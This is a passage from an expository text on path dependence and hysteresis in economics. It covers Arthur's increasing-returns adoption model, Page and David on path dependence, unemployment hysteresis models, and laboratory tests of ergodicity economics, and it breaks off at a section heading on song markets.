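An early lead can matter even when nobody copies anyone else. Alfred Marshall showed in his *Principles* that if several firms' costs fall as they expand, one of them eventually takes over the industry, but he could not determine which. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the working paper behind a widely cited 1989 article, addressed this problem by modelling the choices one at a time.

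Two types of adopter, R and S, arrive in random order and in equal numbers. Each needs new equipment on arrival and keeps it for good. R types naturally prefer technology A and S types prefer B, but the payoff also depends on the numbers $n_A$ and $n_B$ who have already chosen each one:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R type | $a_R+r\,n_A$ | $b_R+r\,n_B$ |
| S type | $a_S+s\,n_A$ | $b_S+s\,n_B$ |

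Here $a_R>b_R$ and $b_S>a_S$. When $r$ and $s$ are positive, returns increase with adoption. An outside observer knows all these payoffs but not the order in which people arrive. Arthur calls events outside the observer's knowledge "historical small events". They need not be random in any sense beyond being unknown to the observer.

Earlier choices affect the next one only through A's lead, $d=n_A-n_B$. While neither option is far ahead, R types choose A and S types choose B, so the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one. An S type switches to A once A's lead exceeds $(b_S-a_S)/s$, and an R type switches to B once B is ahead by more than $(a_R-b_R)/r$. Beyond either threshold, everyone chooses the leader and its lead keeps growing, which is called lock-in.

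Suppose R types value A by 2 units more than B, S types value B by 3 units more than A, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 units to a technology's payoff. A then wins the market if it gets 31 adopters ahead, and B wins if it gets 21 ahead. The standard result for a random walk between two barriers gives A a chance of 21/52, or about 40 percent. In general, A's chance is approximately

$$\frac{s(a_R-b_R)}{s(a_R-b_R)+r(b_S-a_S)}$$

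(The working paper's printed formula has the technologies the wrong way round, as does the equal-odds formula in an online exposition, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*.)

On average, 651 people choose before lock-in. If A wins after exactly that many choices, it has 341 adopters and B has 310, so A's share is only 52 percent when the outcome is effectively fixed. Market share is also a poor indicator of the likely winner before lock-in. A lead of 10 adopters gives A a 60 percent chance of winning whether it is ahead by 15 to 5 or by 305 to 295.

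Arthur compares this case with constant returns, where earlier adoptions have no effect on payoffs, and with diminishing returns, where they reduce them:

| Returns to adoption | How the lead moves | Long-run share of A | Does arrival order affect that share? | Can a small subsidy affect later choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Random walk without limits | One half | No | No |
| Diminishing | Random walk that turns back at two limits | One half | No | Yes |
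| Increasing | Random walk until it crosses a threshold | 0 or 1 | Yes | Not after lock-in |

These results hold in almost every run. Under constant returns, the lead wanders without settling, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of adopters, so it shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the market. The share is therefore ergodic even though the lead is not, and an average-based forecast of the share succeeds. Under increasing returns, A's expected long-run share in the numerical example is 40 percent, but its actual long-run share is never 40 percent.

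### Definitions of path dependence

Paul David, the economic historian who made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of path dependence, defines a path-dependent process in *Path dependence in economic processes* (2005) as one that is non-ergodic. Such a process "cannot shake off the effects of past events", and its long-run distribution depends on its own history. David uses "ergodic" in Samuelson's stronger sense, and his definition covers both the Pólya urn and Arthur's model with increasing returns.

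Page found the term "path dependence" too broad and drew several distinctions within it, including one between history that affects the next outcome and history that affects the long run. Suppose an urn holds black and white balls, and each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. A run of black draws makes white more likely on the next draw, but the share of black balls always approaches one half. So showing that last year's outcome affected this year's does not show that the effect will last.

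Page also calls a process "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path", when it depends on how many past events of each kind occurred but not on their order. The Pólya urn is phat-dependent because drawing three black balls and one white leaves the same contents in any order. If the number of added balls doubles with every draw, order matters. Drawing black then white leaves two black balls and three white, while drawing white then black leaves three black and two white. A forecaster needs only the urn's current contents in either case, but a tally of past draws is enough to work out those contents only when order doesn't matter.

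In Arthur's model, whether order matters can depend on whether one looks at choices or arrivals. Past choices affect the next one only through the number of people who have chosen each technology, but the order in which people arrive can change the outcome. Suppose 100 R types and 100 S types arrive in the numerical example. If the R types come first, all 200 choose A. If the S types come first, all 200 choose B. If the two types alternate, each technology gets 100.

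According to a further result in Page's essay, a process has a unique long-run distribution if it has a finite number of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and some route from every state to every other. Anyone who claims that history matters permanently therefore has to say which condition fails. In Arthur's model there is no route back from lock-in, and in the Pólya urn the number of possible states grows without limit. Page adds that a process that meets all three conditions may still converge too slowly for the prediction to be useful, as in the slow version of Samuelson's money model.

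Path dependence also differs from the chaos described earlier, which magnifies small differences in the starting value. In the Pólya urn, every run starts from the same two balls, and random draws determine where it ends.

### Where increasing returns come from, and what weakens them

Arthur's main example of increasing returns is learning. As people use a technology, engineers find out what goes wrong and improve it, as they did with supersonic aircraft once the early designs had flown. Increasing returns can also come from networks of users. *Path Dependence*, an EH.net encyclopedia entry, gives the example of railway gauge. A railway gains more from a track width when more of its connecting lines use it. Economies of scale lower costs, and Arthur cites evidence that the cost of American rail freight fell as traffic grew denser.

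Expectations can have the same effect before anyone has adopted a technology. If people want whichever standard will eventually prevail, those who believe A will win have a reason to choose A. Arthur thought that such beliefs would usually strengthen the tendency to monopoly, even when they had little basis. But foresight can also reduce the role of chance if adopters base their beliefs on the technologies' prospects rather than on current adoption. If they agree on which technology will be better once it matures, they may choose it even if it has slightly fewer users early on.

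Arthur's adopters have no such foresight, and nobody owns either technology. An owner has a reason to pay for an early lead, because later sales can repay it. In the numerical example, when A has just reached its winning lead of 31, an S type gains only 0.1 units by choosing A over B, so B's owner could win that person back with a discount of slightly more than 0.1 units. Once A is 1,000 ahead, the discount would have to exceed 97 units. Ownership can also limit a leader's share. Dosi and colleagues model firms that cut prices until they reach a target share and then raise them, which gives some later buyers a reason to choose the rival.

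Cheap conversion between technologies also weakens lock-in. For example, an adapter that lets B users connect to A's network reduces the benefit of belonging to the larger group. If the benefit per earlier adopter in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.05 units, the winning leads become 61 and 41, and the average number of choices before lock-in rises from 651 to 2,501, but A's chance of winning hardly changes. Arthur notes that both technologies may survive if learning runs out and their returns level off. Resource limits can reverse the feedback, as when a growing hydroelectric industry uses up the best dam sites.

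Increasing returns can occur without path dependence. Page constructs an urn in which drawing either colour raises that colour's chance on the next draw, but one colour gains so much more that it always takes over. Path dependence can also arise without increasing returns if different choices reinforce each other but not themselves, as when a rail link makes an airport more valuable. David argued that the keyboard market locked in to a wasteful standard, but whether any real market has done so is a separate historical question.

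### What remains predictable

Arthur concluded that even an economist with complete knowledge of supply and demand could not always predict market shares, because events too small for any model to include might decide them. In his own model, the same economist can predict that one technology will take the market, give each one's probability of doing so, and estimate how many choices will be made before that happens, but cannot be sure which technology will win. David likewise noted that an equilibrium may be predictable even when the particular events that select it are not.

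The probabilities are least reliable when the contest is close. In the numerical example, A wins 40 percent of the time when the two types are equally common. If R types make up 51 percent of arrivals, A's chance rises to about 65 percent, and at 55 percent it is above 98 percent. A forecaster who cannot measure the share of R types to within a percentage point or two cannot give useful odds in a close contest. A rough measurement is enough in a lopsided contest, where small events rarely change the result.

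Arthur and Page disagree about why petrol cars beat their rivals. Arthur suggests that petrol gained a small, temporary lead over steam in the late 1890s that proved impossible to overturn. Page argues that petrol had much larger increasing returns than its rivals, partly because drivers could carry it in a can to farms without electricity, so it would win almost every time if history were rerun. Both accounts involve positive feedback, but only Arthur's makes the outcome hard to forecast.

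A supplier of parts for technology A in many separate markets can still plan using the average across those markets, like the lender to a thousand economies. A town that has to choose one kind of equipment needs to know the odds of each outcome and, as adoption proceeds, how far ahead the leading technology is.

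## How a temporary shock can have lasting effects

In Arthur's model, small events matter before a market has settled on a technology. Hysteresis concerns whether a temporary shock, such as a recession or a price spike, can permanently change an economy that has already settled. According to Cross (2014), in *Unemployment*, James Alfred Ewing coined the word in 1881 to describe how the polarisation of magnetised iron and steel wires lagged behind as he twisted them back and forth. Economists use it for at least three things, which have different implications for forecasts: series in which shocks never fade, decisions with separate thresholds for starting and stopping, and economies with more than one stable state. Setterfield (2010), in *Hysteresis*, divides the uses somewhat differently.

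### Shocks that never fade

Let $x_t$ be the percentage gap between output and its old trend, and suppose that

$$x_t=\rho x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is this year's shock and $\rho$ is the share of the gap that survives from one year to the next. If a shock lowers output by 1 percent and $\rho=0.9$, the forecast for ten years ahead falls by $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35 percent. If $\rho=1$, the series has a unit root, and the forecast falls by the full 1 percent for every future year. Only another shock can bring output back to the old trend. An equal and opposite shock does so exactly, whether it arrives next year or in twenty years, because a unit-root series simply adds up its shocks.

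Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, applied this idea to western Europe, where unemployment had risen since the early 1970s and showed no sign of falling. From almost a century of annual data, they estimated that $\rho$ for the unemployment rate was 0.93 in the United Kingdom and 0.90 in the United States. At those values, half of a shock would remain after nearly ten years in the United Kingdom and after six or seven in the United States. Blanchard and Summers defined hysteresis as $\rho=1$ but also used the word loosely for values close to 1.

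Strictly, the unemployment rate cannot have a unit root, because it cannot fall below zero or rise above 100 percent. The typical yearly shock in the American estimate was 2 percentage points. A random walk with shocks of that size, starting at 5 percent, would have about a 31 percent chance of being negative after 25 years. A unit root is therefore at best an approximation for unemployment over a limited period. This objection is much weaker for output, which has no upper limit.

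In *Hysteresis and Economics*, Cross, Grinfeld and Lamba (2009) think it unfortunate that economists call this hysteresis, since physical scientists use the word for a different kind of memory, which comes from switching at thresholds.

### Entering at one price and leaving at another

Amable, Henry and colleagues, in *Complex Remanence vs. Simple Persistence*, give the example of a firm that starts exporting when the exchange rate rises to 40 and stops only when it falls to 20. (A higher rate makes exports more profitable.) If $s_t$ is 1 when the firm exports and 0 when it doesn't, the rule for an exchange rate $p_t$ and thresholds $a$ and $b$ is

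$$s_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_t\ge b\\ 0 & \text{if } p_t\le a\\ s_{t-1} & \text{if } a<p_t<b\end{cases}$$

Suppose the rate is 30 and the firm is out of the market. If the rate rises to 39 and returns to 30, the firm stays out, but if it rises to 40, the firm starts exporting and continues after the rate returns to 30. It stops only when the rate falls to 20.

The thresholds for entry and exit differ because entry has a sunk cost, such as building a distribution network, which the firm cannot recover by leaving. Suppose entry costs 100, the interest rate is 5 percent, and producing one unit a year costs 10. If the price will never change, entry is profitable at any price above 15, the sum of the running cost and the yearly interest on the entry cost. A firm that has already entered should stay as long as the price is above 10.

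Uncertainty widens the gap further. Suppose the price is 16 this year and next year will move permanently to either 22 or 10, with equal chances. The firm receives its revenue at the end of each year. Entering now has an expected profit of 20 in today's money. Waiting a year, and entering only if the price rises to 22, has an expected profit of about 67, because the firm avoids spending 100 to enter a worthless market if the price falls to 10. The expected price is 16 in both calculations, so the expected price alone isn't enough to predict whether the firm will enter. Similarly, a firm that is losing a little money may stay, because if it leaves and the price recovers, it will have to pay the entry cost again to return.

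Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, calculated the prices at which a firm enters and leaves a market when the market price follows a random walk. The entry price is above the running cost plus interest on the entry cost, and the exit price is below the running cost minus interest on any cost of leaving. Dixit found a substantial gap between the two even when sunk costs were small. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends the analysis to other price processes and finds that higher sunk costs tend to widen the gap, while the effect of greater volatility depends on the process.

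### Adding up many firms

Firms have different costs, so their thresholds differ too. The Preisach model, which dates from 1935 and originally described magnets, adds up a large number of these switches:

$$S_t=\iint_{a\le b} g(a,b)\,s_t(a,b)\,da\,db$$

Here $g(a,b)$ is the density of firms with thresholds $a$ and $b$, and $S_t$ is the share of firms in the market.

Suppose firms' exit thresholds $a$ and entry thresholds $b$ are spread evenly over all pairs with $0\le a\le b\le 100$, and that the price starts at 0 with every firm out. As the price rises to $p$, all firms with $b\le p$ enter, and their share is $(p/100)^2$. At a price of 50, 25 percent of firms are in, and at 70, 49 percent are. If the price then returns to 50, the firms in the market with exit thresholds of 50 or more leave, and these make up 4 percent of all firms. The price is back at 50, but the share of firms in the market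 has risen from 25 to 45 percent. The price has to fall to about 21 to bring the share back to 25 percent, and if it then returns to 50, the share rises to 33 percent.

The order of the changes also matters. If the price first reaches 50, falls to 30 and then recovers to 50, the share drops from 25 to 21 percent and then returns to 25. In this example, a fall followed by a rise has no lasting effect, but a rise followed by a fall does. In a unit-root series, the order of past shocks does not affect the current level.

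Some past prices also stop affecting the model's current state. Amable and colleagues follow a price that goes from 50 to 70, down to 40 and up to 75. In the evenly spread example, 40 percent of firms are in the market when the price is 40. When it reaches 75, every firm with an entry threshold of 75 or less is in. That is 56 percent of firms, the same share as if the price had gone straight from 0 to 75, so the earlier peak and trough no longer matter. In general, the current state depends only on the highest peak, the lowest trough since that peak, the highest peak since that trough, and so on up to the present. In a unit-root series, by contrast, every past shock keeps its full effect.

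In this model, the effect of a price change depends only on its size, so a price of 20 that lasts a day drives out as many firms as one that lasts ten years. That may be acceptable for decisions that firms can make quickly, but it is a poor description of workers who lose their skills gradually. The basic model also ignores how entry affects the price, although Cross and colleagues discuss versions that include this effect. The model is hard to apply because researchers seldom know the thresholds, which firms treat as commercially sensitive.

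### Economies with two stable states

A whole economy can also have more than one resting point. Suppose the unemployment rate $u$, in percent, changes each year according to

$$u_{t+1}=u_t-0.004\,(u_t-5)(u_t-10)(u_t-20)$$

Unemployment stays constant if it is at exactly 5, 10 or 20 percent. Below 10 percent it moves towards 5, and above 10 percent it moves towards 20, so 10 percent is the boundary between two stable states.

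If a burst of layoffs raises unemployment from 5 to 9 percent, the rate has fallen to 6.3 percent ten years later. If the burst raises it to 11 percent, the rate has climbed to 17 percent ten years later, even though the layoffs ended in the first year. The mean of the two results, 11.7 percent, is not close to either. The timing of a favourable shock also matters. After the larger burst, an immediate favourable shock of 6 points returns unemployment from 11 to 5 percent, but the same shock ten years later only lowers it from 17 to 11 percent, and it then starts climbing again.

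*Loss of skill during unemployment and the persistence of employment shocks* (Pissarides, 1992) offers one explanation of how a temporary shock can have lasting effects on employment. When unemployed people lose skills, firms gain less from hiring, so they offer fewer jobs. Unemployment then lasts longer, and people lose more skills. Sterk (2016) estimated models of the American labour market that allow for this feedback and found a stable state near 5 percent unemployment and an unstable one near 10 percent. In *Slow Recoveries and Unemployment Traps* (Acharya, Bengui and colleagues, 2021), skill loss and costly retraining can turn a large temporary shock into permanently high unemployment. In *Employment Hysteresis in an Overlapping-Generations Insider-Outsider Model* (1998), reversing a change in technology does not always restore high employment when there are training costs.

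Unemployment can rise above Sterk's estimated boundary of 10 percent and still fall back. American unemployment rose above 14 percent in April 2020 and was below 4 percent by the end of 2021. Most of the people who lost their jobs that April were on temporary layoff and had little time to lose skills, so the boundary presumably depends on who is unemployed and for how long.

### Insiders and outsiders

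Blanchard and Summers traced the persistence of European unemployment to the way wages are set. In their model, employed workers, or insiders, choose a wage before they know how strong demand will be, and the firm then decides how many people to employ. In logarithms, employment is

$$n_t=-c\,w_t+e_t$$

where $w_t$ is the real wage, $e_t$ is the state of labour demand and $c$ measures how strongly employment responds to the wage. Insiders care about their own jobs. In the simplest version, they choose the wage at which they expect the firm to employ as many people as it did last year, so $w_t=(\mathbb{E}[e_t]-n_{t-1})/c$. Putting this wage into the first equation gives

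$$n_t=n_{t-1}+\left(e_t-\mathbb{E}[e_t]\right)$$

When $c=1$, employment follows a random walk. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and demand turns out to be 5 percent weaker than they expected. Five of them lose their jobs and their say over wages. The next year demand recovers, as everyone expected. The remaining 95 workers raise their wage by about 5 percent, so the firm still employs 95. An unexpected boom would restore the lost jobs, and the new recruits would then protect them in the same way.

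The result depends on workers losing their influence as soon as they lose their jobs. If they kept it indefinitely, employment would return to its old level once the shock had passed. Blanchard and Summers thought it plausible that workers lose their influence only after some time out of work. A short recession would then have no lasting effect on employment, while a long one would change its level permanently. This fits their data better than a pure random walk does, because most of the persistence they found came from a few large changes in the level around which unemployment fluctuated.

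According to Blanchard and Summers, insiders resist letting firms hire outsiders at lower pay because these recruits might one day control wage setting. They took the rarity of such two-tier pay as evidence for their theory. They conceded that employment would tend to recover if firms' bargaining power grew as wages rose. The later record also suggests that the effect was less than permanent. European unemployment eventually fell well below its mid-1980s level, as Cerra, Fatás and Saxena point out in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*.

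### Lost skills, investment and research

People who are out of work for a long time may lose skills and contacts, and employers may take a long gap as a sign of a poor worker. Some stop looking or retire early. *Hysteresis in Unemployment* (Blanchard and Summers, 1986) discusses the theory that the long-term unemployed put much less downward pressure on wages than people who have just lost their jobs. If so, inflation can start to rise while many people are still unemployed. A boom can have the opposite effect. In the United States, women old enough to have worked during the Second World War were more likely to be in the labour force in 1950 than expected from earlier trends.

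Blanchard and Summers doubted that this channel could explain all the persistence in Europe. Early retirement, for example, should shrink the labour force instead of raising the unemployment rate, and it is unclear why anyone would respond to a temporary downturn with an irreversible decision. More recent evidence gives the channel more support. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues, 2025) found that lasting effects came through long-term unemployment and lower labour force participation, and that they affected the least productive workers most.

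Recessions also reduce investment, so firms later have fewer machines and buildings for workers to use. Blanchard and Summers were sceptical of this explanation for unemployment. Many countries had cut investment heavily in the 1930s but raised employment quickly when they rearmed, and many reached full employment after the war despite losing much of their civilian capital.

Research and new technology matter more for output than for unemployment. Suppose an economy normally grows by 2 percent a year because firms improve their products and methods, and a recession stops these improvements for a year. When growth returns to 2 percent, output remains 2 percent below its old path. In a country that normally grows by 6 percent, the same lost year leaves output 6 percent below. Output then has a unit root even though the growth rate recovers completely. Cerra and colleagues cite ample evidence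 that research spending falls in recessions, which counts against the theory that recessions help by freeing resources for innovation. Some theorists also expected recessions to help by closing uncompetitive firms. Furlanetto and colleagues found little change in output per worker after the recessions they studied, so in those cases the lasting damage seems to have come mainly through employment rather than lost innovation.

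### Forecasting after a shock

If output has a unit root, a forecaster should start from its latest level and add average growth, ignoring the old trend line.

For unemployment, the rate to which it returns may itself move. A simple version, which Cross discusses, is

$$u^*_t=(1-c)\,u^*_{t-1}+c\,u_{t-1}$$

where $u^*$ is the equilibrium rate and $c$ now measures the degree of hysteresis. Take the CBO's noncyclical rate of 4.2 percent and suppose that $c=0.1$. If a recession holds unemployment at 6.2 percent for three years, the equilibrium rate rises to about 4.7 percent, and a forecast of a return to 4.2 percent will be half a point too low even after the recovery is complete. The economist Laurence Ball found that no single value of $c$ fits the data, since high unemployment sometimes raises the equilibrium rate and sometimes does not. Setting $c$ to zero is also a strong assumption. According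 to Stockhammer and Calvert Jump (2022), in *An Estimation of Unemployment Hysteresis*, the European Commission's estimates of equilibrium unemployment do this in effect, since they exclude hysteresis by assumption.

In the threshold model, output returns to trend after some shocks but not others. Suppose demand has been rising since its last trough. If it dips but stays above that trough, the firms that leave come back when demand recovers. If it falls below the trough, some of the firms that leave will not return when demand recovers. A forecaster whose records contain only mild recessions could therefore find that output always returned to trend, and be badly wrong about the next severe recession.

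When an economy has two stable states, the forecaster needs the probability that it has crossed the boundary between them. Early data help very little, because change is slowest near the boundary. In the unemployment example, the rate falls by 0.18 percentage points in the first year after a shock that takes it to 9 percent, and rises by 0.22 points after a shock that takes it to 11 percent. Ordinary yearly noise would easily hide the difference.

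### Slow recovery or none

Statisticians usually test for a unit root by estimating $\rho$ and checking whether it is far enough below 1. Estimates tend to come out too low when the true value is 1, so the test requires a large gap. With about 100 observations, the estimate must be nearly 2.9 standard errors below 1 to reject a unit root at the 5 percent level. Blanchard and Summers reported standard errors of 0.04. On these rounded figures, the American estimate is 2.5 standard errors below 1 and the British estimate is 1.75, so this simple test does not reject a unit root for either country, even with nearly a century of data for each.

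Settling the matter would require much longer records. By a rough calculation, if 90 percent of a shock persists from one year to the next, the test needs well over a century of annual data to have an even chance of rejecting a unit root. If 97 percent persists, it needs more than four centuries of data. Quarterly data add little, because the number of recoveries in the record matters more than the number of observations.

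Leslie, Wharton and Pu (1995), in *Hysteresis versus Persistence in Unemployment*, showed with simulated data that unemployment can look like a random walk when it actually returns to trend. The opposite mistake is also possible. Amable and colleagues fed pure noise into a Preisach model, in which temporary shocks can have lasting effects, to generate 2,000 series of 100 observations each. They rejected a unit root in 77 percent of the series. Rejecting a unit root therefore does not show that an economy is free of hysteresis.

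Estimates of a shock's lasting effect can depend as much on the statistical model as on the data. Cerra and colleagues compare two approaches to American output. One implied that an unexpected 1 percent change in output eventually moves its level by about 1.5 percent, and the other by about 0.6 percent. Models that concentrate on the first few years after a shock can miss a weak tendency to return to trend over decades. A single large break in the trend can also make a series that otherwise returns to trend look as if it has a unit root.

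The distinction may hardly matter for a ten-year forecast, as in the slow version of Samuelson's money model. If the gap shrinks by 3 percent a year, 74 percent of it remains after a decade.

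## Laboratory and online experiments

Economists can observe only one history of a national economy, which makes it hard to tell whether a recovery is slow or not happening at all, or whether a product succeeded through luck or quality. Experimenters can start the same small market several times and compare the results. They can also have the same person make choices under different rules for how wealth accumulates, which tests whether people pursue the long-run growth of their wealth, as ergodicity economics predicts.

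### The same gamble under two rules

Suppose a player with 1,000 points must choose repeatedly between two coin tosses. In the first round, the riskier toss leaves 500 or 2,000 points, and the safer one leaves 900 or 1,300. Under an additive rule, the amounts won and lost stay fixed in later rounds, so the riskier toss adds an average of 250 points per toss and the safer one adds 100. Under a multiplicative rule, the proportions stay fixed instead. The riskier toss then halves or doubles wealth and produces no long-run growth, while the safer one produces about 8 percent per toss. A player who maximises time-average growth therefore takes the riskier toss under the additive rule and the safer one under the multiplicative rule.

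Researchers usually summarise such choices with the utility function

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}$$

which becomes $\ln x$ when $\eta=1$. Here $\eta$ measures aversion to risk, as $\gamma$ did in the portfolio rule. A person with $\eta=0$ cares only about mean wealth, and higher values mean more caution. Growth maximisation predicts $\eta=0$ under the additive rule and $\eta=1$ under the multiplicative one. If people instead apply one fixed utility function of this kind to each choice, $\eta$ can differ between people but should not change with the rule.

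Meder and colleagues ran the first test of this prediction in Copenhagen and reported it in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. Eighteen people took part on two days, starting each day with 1,000 kroner (about 155 dollars). They lay in a brain scanner and watched nine images that changed their wealth. On the additive day, each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the multiplicative day, each image multiplied wealth by a fixed factor, from roughly one half to roughly two. The participants then made 312 choices a day between gambles, each with an even chance of one of two images. They saw no results while choosing. At the end of the day, the computer picked ten of their chosen gambles at random and applied the outcomes to their wealth.

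The estimate of $\eta$ was about 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day, with an average within-person rise of 1.00 (95 percent interval 0.83 to 1.17). But linear and logarithmic utility ranked the gambles differently in only 25 of each day's 312 choices. In those, participants chose the gamble with the higher expected logarithm 72 percent of the time on the multiplicative day and 49 percent on the additive day. These choices, which separate the two functions most directly, therefore show no preference for linear utility on the additive day. The evidence for that preference comes from the model fitted to all the choices.

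### Objections to the Copenhagen experiment

Commenting on a preliminary version, Doctor and colleagues objected that participants received only the final sum, while the analysis treated the result of each choice as money in hand. This matters because a person with one stable utility function can then make choices that look like a switch between two. In the opening example with fixed amounts, the riskier toss leaves an average of 26,000 points after 100 rounds, compared with 11,000 for the safer one, and comes out ahead about 97 percent of the time. Someone with logarithmic utility of *final* wealth would choose it if the experimenter replaced the rare debt with a token payment. With fixed proportions, the same person would choose the safer toss. The effect was probably weaker in Copenhagen, where only ten gambles counted each day and the average gains were smaller.

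The researchers also limited wealth during the experiment. In the learning phase, they used only sequences of images that kept wealth between 0 and 5,000 kroner, and they restricted each day's payout to between 0 and 2,000 kroner. Doctor and colleagues argue that these limits made neither process purely additive or multiplicative. The lower limit is the bigger problem, because subtraction can take wealth below zero but multiplication by a positive factor can't. A participant who expected the experimenters to forgive debts had a reason to take more risk on the additive day, which is also what the theory predicts. Meder and colleagues acknowledged that the lower limit might affect the additive day more.

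Another objection is that ambiguity, which in economics means not knowing the probabilities, may have affected the results. People tend to underestimate compound growth, so participants may have found it harder to judge how their choices on the multiplicative day would affect their final payment. If they disliked ambiguity, they would have chosen more cautiously that day, which would have raised the estimated $\eta$.

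Doctor and colleagues also point out that people may weight an even chance of winning at less than one half when they make decisions. This would distort the estimates on both days, so it casts more doubt on how close the estimates are to 0 and 1 than on the rise from one day to the other.

### Choosing with and without a clock

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, describe a simpler online experiment with 81 economics students in Brussels. The students saw the possible gains and losses as numbers and made 40 choices under each rule, including five easy ones to check that they understood the task. In the other 35, both gambles had the same mean but one had a wider spread. For example, one gamble might multiply wealth by 0.7 or 1.3 and the other by 0.9 or 1.1. Both leave expected wealth unchanged,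 but the compound factor is 0.95 for the riskier gamble and 0.995 for the safer one. Under the additive rule, gambles with equal means also have equal time-average growth, so a growth maximiser has no reason to prefer either.

About half the students saw a clock counting up beside each choice, though it set no deadline. The clock made no detectable difference under the additive rule, but under the multiplicative rule, students who saw it chose the safer gamble more often than those who didn't (p = 0.00007). Vanhoyweghen suggests that students with plenty of time compared expected values, as their courses had taught them, while the others relied on an intuition closer to growth maximisation.

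The experiment gives limited support to that interpretation. The researchers compared students with and without a clock under each rule, but did not test whether the same students became more cautious when gains compounded, because they thought risk was too difficult to compare across the two rules. They also appear to have treated each student's 35 answers as independent, which would exaggerate the statistical significance of the result. Only the six students with the most final capital won a prize, which rewarded taking risks for an extreme result. If Vanhoyweghen is right, growth maximisation describes quick judgements better than careful ones, which would make it a poorer guide to decisions that people think over, such as how to invest a pension.

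### A larger test with visible wealth

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), including Ole Peters, reused the Copenhagen design in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, with more participants and several changes in response to its critics. They registered the design and main analyses before collecting any data. They also committed to recruiting at least 50 and at most 150 people, and to stopping once a Bayes factor passed 10, meaning that the data were more than ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under its rival.

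The researchers recruited 68 people and analysed data from 58, excluding eight who failed a simple test of whether they had learned which images were better and two who should not have been admitted. People with training in finance, mathematics, psychology or similar fields could not take part.

All participants completed an additive and a multiplicative session in random order, with a break of more than ten minutes between them. Each session began with a wealth total of 1,000 points, which stayed visible throughout. Participants first watched nine images change this total 135 times, then made 160 choices between pairs of images, with 2.2 seconds for each choice. A coin toss settled each gamble immediately, and the screen showed the new total. Participants received 500 kroner for taking part, plus a payment based on their final points that averaged 500 kroner (about 75 dollars) and could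 reach 5,000.

The group estimate of $\eta$ was 0.10 in the additive session (95 percent interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 in the multiplicative session (0.66 to 1.46). All 58 people had a higher estimate in the multiplicative session. The difference appeared in both halves of the choices, so continued learning does not explain it. Differences in luck or in how much wealth varied do not explain it either.

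Still, people who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be more cautious in the other (correlation 0.44, 95 percent interval 0.21 to 0.63). A theory in which everyone maximises growth and only circumstances differ does not predict this. Age, sex, income and standard risk questionnaires did little to explain who was more cautious. Skjold and colleagues conclude that a complete theory must include both the way wealth changes and personal traits, though the way wealth changes mattered more in their experiment.

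In an earlier betting game by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey, gains compounded and players chose their own stakes. The average stake was about 15 percent of wealth, fairly close to the growth-maximising 20 percent, but stakes varied widely between players and from round to round. Because gains always compounded, the game could not test whether players would have bet differently under another rule.

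### Why the Bayes factors are so large

Skjold and colleagues report a Bayes factor above $10^{43}$ for the rise in risk aversion. Its size depends heavily on how they estimated each person's $\eta$. Because 160 choices give a noisy estimate, they used partial pooling, which pulls each person's estimate towards the group average for the same session. This usually makes individual estimates more accurate, and a formal comparison strongly favoured it for these data. But it also makes people look more alike, and the test measures the average rise relative to how much the rise varies between people.

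Suppose the average rise is 1 and, without pooling, individual rises have a standard deviation of 1. With 58 people, the average is then 7.6 standard errors above zero. If pooling reduces the standard deviation to one sixth, the same average is about 46 standard errors above zero, without any more data. In this example, the ratio of the average rise to the standard deviation of individual rises increases from 1 to 6. The reported ratio is 5.98.

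The test also treats the pooled estimates as exact and separate measurements, although each is uncertain and depends partly on other people's choices. The finding that $\eta$ rose for all 58 people should be read with caution, because pooling can turn a small, noisy fall into a rise. But the unpooled estimates also show higher risk aversion for the group in the multiplicative session, so pooling did not create the overall effect.

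Another Bayes factor, about $4\times10^{121}$, favours growth maximisation over a model in which each person has the same $\eta$ in both sessions. Bayes factors multiply across people, so an average of about 125 per person would produce that total. Growth maximisation therefore fits these choices far better than one particular version of expected utility theory, but other explanations remain possible, such as a stable utility of final payment or a dislike of ambiguity. Doctor and colleagues add that even a flawless refutation of expected utility theory would not be news to economists, many of whom already use prospect theory, which allows people to treat gains, losses and probabilities differently.

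### How much the new design settles

The evidence that people become more cautious when gains compound is fairly strong. Skjold and colleagues found this effect in their main data, in a pilot and in a reanalysis of the original Copenhagen data. The reason is less clear, because the new design only partly addresses the earlier objections.

Participants no longer had to guess their wealth, and every choice affected it immediately. But points became money only at the end, so a stable utility of final payment could still explain some of the change. The researchers removed the limits on wealth from the learning phase, but kept controls on very high and very low wealth during the choices. They also capped the payment at 5,000 kroner, ten times the average.

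A cap on payouts can make a person who cares only about expected money behave more like a growth maximiser. In the earlier 1.5-or-0.6 coin gamble, capping the payout at ten times the stake would cut the expected result of 100 tosses from 131 units to about 0.8. Such a person would accept the gamble without the cap and refuse it with it in place. How much this affected the experiment depends on what participants knew or guessed about the limits.

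Ambiguity is probably smaller than before, since participants watched their wealth change throughout. Skjold and colleagues also found no systematic difference between the sessions in how accurately people picked the better of two images. But people can pick the better image with little idea of whether it multiplies wealth by 1.4 or by 1.7, so this result does not show that they understood the sizes of the changes equally well in both sessions.

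If time pressure made the Brussels students more cautious when gains compounded, the limit of 2.2 seconds per choice may have done the same in Copenhagen. Skjold and colleagues did not include a group with more time, so their results do not show whether choices would still match growth maximisation if participants had longer to think. They also tested only two rules of growth, over less than a day, with participants who could not lose their own money.

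### Rerunning a market for songs

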